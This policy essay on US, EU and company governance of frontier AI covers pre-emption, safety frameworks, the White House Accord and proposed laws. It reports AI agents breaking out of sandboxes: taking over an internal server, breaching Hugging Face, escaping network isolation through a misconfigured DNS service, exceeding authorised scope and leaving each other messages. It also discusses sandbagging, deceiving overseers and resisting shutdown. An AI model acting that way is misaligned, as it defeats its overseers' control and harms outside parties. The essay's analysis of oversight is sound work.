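A federal law could override, or "pre-empt", the American state laws. The Trump administration has pressed for this since at least December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this effort had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

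In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit state regulation of AI. Its framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, but says they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). That would remove the basis of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers rather than users. The Senate had already rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

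In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day breach could have cost the invented company $30 million. That is well below the European maximum, but it would have given the company a reason to end a breach quickly.

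Supporters of a single federal law argue that different state rules burden companies and slow innovation. The burden is real, though New York reduced it for frontier developers by copying much of California's law. Critics fear that Congress will remove stronger state protections. Both the freeze and the audit duties in the June draft would have expired after three years, and states would have had to start again if Congress did not renew them.

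Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Courts might struggle to decide which law is stricter if, for example, a state required more frequent audits but set lower fines.

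Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026. SB 53 therefore remains enforceable, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 as planned, and developers in Illinois still have to prepare for their first audits in 2028.

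## How company promises differ from legal duties

The leading American developers wrote policies on catastrophic risk before any law required them to. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies name dangerous capabilities in advance, test their models for them, and promise to respond if a model has one. California, New York and the EU later used the same idea in their rules on safety plans.

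### What the three policies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model at the High level makes a known kind of severe harm much easier to cause, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way, so it needs safeguards even during development. The levels apply to three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI lists other dangers as Research Categories, mostly because it can't yet measure them well enough. The Research Categories include much of the behaviour that governments call loss of control.

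| Capability | Status | What the model can do | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Tracked, High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Security controls at the High standard |
| Self-improvement | Tracked, Critical | Fully automate AI research | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
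| Autonomous replication | Research | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Deceive overseers or sabotage the safeguards | Show that the safeguards withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Research | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Use better elicitation, or assume a cautious upper estimate of ability |

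Autonomous replication belonged to one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories until April 2025, when OpenAI moved it out because it considered its account of how the harm would occur too immature. If tests now showed that a model could copy itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI would respond by returning the subject to the Tracked Categories, where it would still have to define the thresholds.

Either of two signs marks OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI does not define further. The second, more exact sign is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. At that speed, about three new generations would appear in the first three months, so a company that waited for the second sign would halt only after the acceleration was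 well under way.

OpenAI's threshold for harm is also higher than California's. Under its framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 300 people could meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but fall outside the framework, although OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms.

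OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers if they are available and it decides that a model warrants them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its framework, the levels closest to loss of control concern models that can speed up or automate AI research, and models that reason well enough about their own situation to undermine human control. Before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. For the most advanced research abilities, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. It proposes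 automated monitoring of the chain of thought to guard against deceptive models. It has promised further research, but no particular safeguard, for models whose reasoning this monitoring can't follow.

Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy's thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and systems that could automate or greatly accelerate research. The company now sets out its planned safety work in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and its view of the remaining danger in Risk Reports.

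### The White House Accord

The six companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a much shorter set of promises. The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and, for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of control:

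1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
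3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They wrote that it may make sense to put the four steps into law as the technology develops, but that they would take them regardless.

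The Accord's clause on hacking comes closest to addressing loss of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it with the series of breaches that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The Accord does not mention self-copying or resistance to shutdown. A model could also deceive its overseers for months without entering any system it was barred from.

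As signed, the Accord had no deadline, no penalty and no procedure for stopping a release. Business Standard reports that it also has no common auditor or single testing method. The phrase "as intended" further weakens the audits, because the company decides what it intends. For example, before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor could have passed OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring because it worked where the company intended, even though it did not cover the hacking tests.

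Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring cites as a precedent the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The firm also notes that the Accord refers to everyone "training and deploying frontier models", although only six companies signed it. Many more companies deploy such models than train them.

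The dates came two months later. On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed on them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
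| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies need to have the standards they will be audited against. The companies have also promised only to aim for the board meeting. Still, outsiders can check whether the companies meet the dates, and a company that has not named an auditor by January will have to explain why.

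### Five questions for a promise or a law

| Question | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | White House Accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | OpenAI | Nobody; it has none | The developer, in its published plan | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Who checks? | An internal group, and outsiders when OpenAI sees a need | An auditor the company hires | No routine check; the attorney general can investigate | External evaluators in most cases, and the Commission |
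| Who must be told? | The public, with redactions; employees can request a summary | The board committee | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office |
| What does a breach cost? | "Appropriate and proportional corrective action" | No set penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possibly withdrawal of the model |
| Who can change the rule? | OpenAI | The signatories | The developer can change its plan; only the legislature can change the duty to have one | The provider can change its plan; only EU institutions can change the Act |

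The laws have changed little in the first row. Under SB 53, a developer still chooses its own danger level, much as it did when its policy was voluntary. The larger differences are in the last two rows, because a company can withdraw its entire voluntary policy at any time but can't repeal a statute or set its own fine.

A promise can still be stricter than a law on a particular point. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, for instance, has no counterpart in SB 53.

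OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

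Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's score 9. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 4, OpenAI's rule would let it lower its own to just above 4, provided it judged that this added little to the risk. A rival with the same rule could not respond by going lower, since it is already the less protective of the two. The rule prevents a downward spiral between two companies that both follow it, but a careless third company without the rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

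### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause developing a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. The argument for such a condition is that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, the others determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses both its influence and the advanced models it needs for safety research. But the condition removes the promise when it would matter most, since a company with a long lead could pause without falling behind anyway.

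SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks, but it would not have prevented the change. Developers can revise the plans they publish under the law without official approval. Even if Anthropic's plan had included the promise, the company would only have had to publish the new version and a justification by 26 March. The law sets no standard for the justification, so saying that competitors would not have paused would probably be enough.

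The law gives some protection when a developer makes such a change. The developer can't stop following a promise in its plan while leaving the promise on its website. It also can't tell customers that it would pause in cases where its current policy would let it continue, because that could be a false statement about catastrophic risk. Employees, journalists and investors learn of the change soon enough to object, but the developer can ignore them.

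However, SB 53 probably never covered this promise. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance framework counts as the plan, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to justify removing it.

In Europe the change had less effect. Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, which allows it to continue only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code makes no exception for a company that is behind its rivals. Anthropic writes the criteria for that judgement, so it could try to accept more risk when a competitor catches up. But it would have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable, and a competitor's recklessness does not make Anthropic's own model safer. For models that the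 AI Act covers, the European condition is therefore stronger than Anthropic's current policy, and arguably closer to the one it gave up.

### How a company's policy becomes a duty

OpenAI also keeps two documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. Its main policy is still the Preparedness Framework, which includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

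OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more subjects in some respects than its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit that framework's definition of severe harm, and the framework has no single category for loss of control. The contents list of the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for both harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU Code requires signatories to assess both, so OpenAI could not leave them out as it had in its own policy.

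One of OpenAI's newer rules shows how a promise can acquire legal force. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

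Suppose the alert comes at 2:00 and the staff let the model run until 5:00. The consequences depend on where OpenAI has written the rule:

- **In a blog post only.** OpenAI has broken a public promise. Customers may complain, and a regulator could try to show that the post misled them, but SB 53's duty to follow the plan does not apply.
- **In its plan under SB 53.** OpenAI has failed to comply with its own plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million without showing that the delay hurt anyone.
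- **In its plan under the EU Code.** OpenAI must address the failure when it next reviews the plan. The Commission can ask for the records and could fine the company if the failure also breached the AI Act, for example because it left a systemic risk without adequate mitigation.

The 30-minute rule is easy to enforce because anyone with the activity log can check it. A cautious lawyer might therefore put "promptly" in the legal document and leave the 30 minutes in the blog post. Keeping two documents makes this easier, and it can be legitimate, since a company may want to test a rule before binding itself to it. Readers can find out what a developer has to do by checking whether each promise appears in the document it publishes under the law.

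The law also gives companies a reason to define their terms carefully. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it considered to have no practical role in its work. Some experts welcomed the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. OpenAI could make that change without taking a legal step, but if it now made a material change to its plan under SB 53, it would have to publish a written justification.

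### Pauses that no law clearly required

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It cleared each kind of work separately before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

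SB 53 did not require any of this unless OpenAI's own plan did. The EU Code might have required it if the AI Act covered the models and OpenAI could no longer judge their risk acceptable. But the Commission did not publicly order a pause.

The stronger controls soon failed. On 20 September a research model in training used a misconfigured DNS service (the system that looks up internet addresses) to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. None of the frontier AI laws requires such a switch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a combination of alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

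The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue over a loss-of-control problem before the model had reached customers. But shelving a release does not by itself end a model's internal use, and staff may give it wider access to the company's systems than a customer would.

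OpenAI's handling of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had already raised questions about its promise to halt development. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It kept many Astra workloads paused but let others continue under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, because its framework requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But outsiders could not have determined this from the framework, which contained no such standard. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still planning the update.

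Anthropic also announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, half a year after it dropped its general promise to pause. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but nobody could have held Anthropic to this pause if it had been more expensive.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to accepting third-party evaluators who would work inside it, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same. This could go further than the EU Code, which requires external evaluators at certain points and exempts models similar enough to a safe one. An evaluator present every day might have asked why agents were leaving each other messages in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. How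 much these evaluators can achieve will depend on who can dismiss them, whether they can see internal models, and whether they can speak to a regulator without the company's consent.

### Whether companies can govern themselves

One advantage of self-governance is that companies can change their own rules faster than governments can change the law. OpenAI changed its monitoring rules within weeks of the July breach and added another for Astra after its finding of 7 August. A legislature would not yet have held hearings, and even China's product-safety procedure allows 18 months for a standard on agents. A company can also withdraw a rule that proves useless, while a bad statute may stay in force for years.

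Companies can abandon a good rule as quickly as they adopt it. Anthropic needed no outside approval to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring only after its agents had broken into another company. A law can also let methods change quickly while keeping the duty fixed, as the EU Code does by requiring "state of the art" tests without naming them.

Companies' technical expertise is harder for governments to match. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates, then passes doubtful cases to more powerful automated investigators. Few legislators could have specified such a system, and one who tried in 2024 would probably have required something that was soon out of date. Company engineers also know which servers hold the model's weights and which services connect to the internet.

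Companies know how their own monitors work, which is a good reason to let them design their safeguards. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger everyone else has to accept, because technical knowledge gives them no special authority over that question. A regulator can also hire experts, or require a company to explain itself to them. This costs money, as the European Commission's shortage of safety staff shows, but governments could prevent such a shortage by paying for the staff.

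The most serious objection to relying on promises is that competition can make them hard to keep. A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not, even if the managers of both would prefer to go slower. Anthropic's new condition and OpenAI's clause on rivals show that both companies expect competitors to affect how careful they can be.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused work despite intense competition, and OpenAI withheld a finished model. These decisions are evidence in favor of self-governance and should make critics less certain that companies will always put release dates first. However, the known pauses were short and followed incidents that had already attracted investigators and bad publicity. It is much less clear that a company would stop for a year because of a warning that only its own staff had seen.

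Companies can't easily relieve competitive pressure by agreeing to slow down together, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the regular meetings under the Accord could raise similar concerns. A statute that imposed the same delay on every developer it covered would avoid the need for a private agreement, but some competitive pressure from other developers would remain.

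The conflict of interest would exist even without competitors. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and further safety work costing $200 million would remove that risk. For society, the expected loss without the work is:

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

The work is clearly worth doing. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is:

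0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A management that thought only about the company's finances would skip the work.

Managers also have other motives. They and their families would live with the consequences of a catastrophe, some founded their companies because they feared one, and employees can resign or speak out. These motives probably explain part of what happened in 2026. But they vary between companies and can change with the chief executive. Under OpenAI's framework, the executives who can overrule the safety group are also responsible for the company's growth. An outside authority that can demand the evidence and impose a large enough penalty would make the decision depend less on who is in charge.

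## Proposals for stricter rules

Current laws let developers choose the level of danger at which they must act, and no American frontier AI law requires official approval before a release. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards instead. They argued that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that outsiders could not tell whether companies kept even their own commitments. Proposals for stricter rules range from federal hazard levels to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

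### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author or sponsor, proposes that government agencies choose the thresholds instead of developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels are modelled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels that determine precautions in biological laboratories. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

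The framework lets the agencies define the levels. For loss of control, one level might apply once a model can work unsupervised for a day, and require developers to test it in a sealed environment. The next might apply once a model has left such an environment, and require a federal examiner to approve each new run. Such a rule would have prevented OpenAI from resuming testing on its own judgement on 7 July 2026, two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal server.

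Under one proposal, a team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to its facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the company was still building a model. The proposal is based on the work of American bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors. It would give officials access that the state laws do not. The examiners would not need the company's consent, unlike the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

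The framework is weaker on penalties. It specifies them only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence missions, where a company could face civil liability if it knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs. It includes no penalty for a company that sells only to consumers and disregards an examiner's findings.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would back a similar system with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Models would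 have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have been able to claim compensation from OpenAI without waiting for a regulator to decide whether the breach was a reportable incident.

Most of these measures, including the new standards for developers, would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law. The emergency power would apply almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government could stop a model but would have few of the inspections that might help it decide when to do so.

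### Licences and mandatory federal tests

In September 2025, before the breaches of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have required the Department of Energy to test advanced models and barred developers from deploying a model unless they took part in the testing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would check the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office might not receive a Model Report until the day of release. A licence required only for release would not cover a model that the developer kept for its own research.

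Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Defying an emergency order for 30 days could cost a company $600 million, the same as the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

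The bill would probably not have covered the breach that preceded it. It would apply to a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing and the operator earned at least $500 million the year before from offering it to others. It would also exclude incidents that happen during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was never on sale.

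Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold federal charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Both kinds would be renewable every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to prove in an isolated government facility that the system is safe. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Her proposal is a framework rather than a bill and does not yet define an AI company, so a bank that builds its own fraud detector can't tell whether it would need a charter.

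Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a much narrower power to block models. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape their developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

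Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. He has a point, because the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models in June without first convincing a judge. Whether the draft would prevent the government from doing this again depends on how a court interprets "suspend". However, the draft lists escape from control as a ground for stopping a model, which the export statute does not.

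### Pacing automated AI research

None of the laws in force limits how quickly a developer may hand its research over to AI. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which models do most of the work of building their successors and each generation speeds up the next. CBS News reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of such research.

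Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, propose that if pacing becomes necessary, the government should first specify thresholds at which automated AI research probably poses severe risks. When a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so for now *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends only preparations that would be useful anyway.

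Preparation starts with finding out how far companies have automated their research. Most of this information is exempt from any duty to disclose it. Fist and colleagues would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks and which incidents occur, but would leave publication of the underlying science voluntary. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would also require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. That report would come before any harm occurred, whereas SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury.

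Three other proposals would set limits directly:

- **Bounds on growth.** The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI standards center make companies specify and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Companies could also have to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.
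- **A cap on computing power.** Officials in California have recommended that the state be able to limit how much computing a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research, according to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.
- **A waiting period.** Dario Amodei suggested on 30 November that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports.

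A waiting period would slow research most when research was fastest. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each model with the help of the last one. Without a wait, it could produce about six generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 150 days, and the company would produce two or three. If automation later cut the building time to ten days, the company could produce 36 generations a year without the rule but fewer than four with it:

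365 / (10 + 90) = 3.65

The company could keep doing research with its older model during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.

A cap on computing would be easier to check than a limit on capability, because companies keep records of their chips. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the chips were being used for human or AI research. If a model designs 1,000 experiments and an engineer approves the list in five minutes, the company could describe the work as human research. Regulators would also need to lower the cap regularly, because better methods let companies do more with the same chips.

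OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that shift incentives and help companies coordinate, and promises to follow with concrete proposals on pacing. Anthropic has already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though no law required it to.

### Banning superintelligence

Representative Casar and Senator Sanders consider slowing the AI race insufficient, and their bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Present rules let developers build a system of any ability if they manage the risks, while a permanent ban rests on the assumption that nobody will be able to manage them.

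Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in an essay for Persuasion that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement. He sees no technical way for people to keep control of AI far more capable than themselves, and he argues that a single careful company could not stop a careless rival. Under the agreement, member states would police their own companies and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

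Miotti thinks other countries could verify compliance because advanced AI depends on few suppliers and large buildings. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Big data centers are visible in satellite images, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

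These methods show where somebody could train a powerful model, but not what the model can do. A data center that trains a weather model may look the same from orbit as one that trains a superintelligence, so inspectors would need access to the computers. A ban that took effect only once a system was superintelligent would also come too late, so a workable treaty would have to prohibit something earlier, such as a training run above a certain size or research without human oversight.

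Miotti warns that monitoring could become impossible within a few years as methods and chips improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs a gigawatt of power today would need about 4 megawatts after five years, which an ordinary data center can supply. His comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. No country has used them in war since 1945, but several acquired them despite the non-proliferation treaty, and by his account a single successful violation of the AI rules could be fatal.

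| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How they check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hazard levels | The model's hazard level | Federal agencies | Resident federal examiners | Penalties stated only for military and intelligence AI |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or serious and immediate danger | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties, blocked release |
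| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Company reports | Shutdown order; up to $20 million a day for defiance |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of mass casualties or very large damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Registered outside evaluators | Court order halting the model |
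| Institute for Progress plan | Threshold for automated AI research | US government | Disclosure by companies | Incentives to shift resources |
| Miotti's treaty | Development of superintelligence | Member governments | Chip supply, satellite images | Export controls and sanctions |

### Objections to stricter rules

Pankit Desai, who heads the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubts that officials could enforce Amodei's plan. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, he says that pacing depends on capability thresholds and that Amodei concedes the measurements needed for them are still in development. This is a serious problem for hazard levels and for any rule that blocks a model automatically, but it matters less for a waiting period or a cap on computing, because inspectors can measure time and computing.

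*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also defends official hazard levels. Without a common scale, it argues, regulators can't set requirements and courts have little basis for deciding who is liable. A crude official scale could be better than several private ones, as long as the agencies revised it often.

A licence also implies that officials can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with early aviation, where regulators learned how to make flying safe from decades of accidents, and says there is little prospect of certifying a model as safe today. It adds that if people could lose control of AI permanently, learning from accidents would be too dangerous. The comparison therefore supports going slowly with AI, even though it weakens the case for certificates.

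Desai also suspects the motives of American developers, who he argues are losing business to cheaper Chinese models and would benefit from barriers that they define themselves. Most of the proposals exempt small companies; Anthropic's draft covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Such exemptions protect start-ups until they grow, but they do not prevent tests that suit the leading companies' own methods. Government-written standards would answer this objection better than Anthropic's draft does.

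Others fear the government more than the companies. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects security agencies to take control of frontier AI whether or not its developers agree, because the dangers are real and companies can't promise to prevent every theft or misuse. A government that controlled chips and advanced models could then use AI to police everyone else's access to the technology and make its own control permanent. Leicht proposes dividing this power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

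The proposals follow this advice unevenly. The hazard framework forbids its examiners to interfere with content moderation or business decisions, but it lets intelligence agencies help write the levels. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval for every halt, which protects well against abuse but is too slow for a fast incident. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, lasted three days. A law could instead let officials stop a model for up to 72 hours on their own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

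Many opponents argue that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not. Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Fist and colleagues answer that the United States should extend its lead over China to gain time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Miotti replies that no government gains from a system that could overpower its own security forces.

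Both replies have gaps. A lead helps little if rivals can steal the weights, and governments will accept Miotti's argument only if they share his view of the danger. Rivalry is a much better argument against a national ban than against examiners, who need not delay a company that already has adequate safeguards.

### Where official work stands

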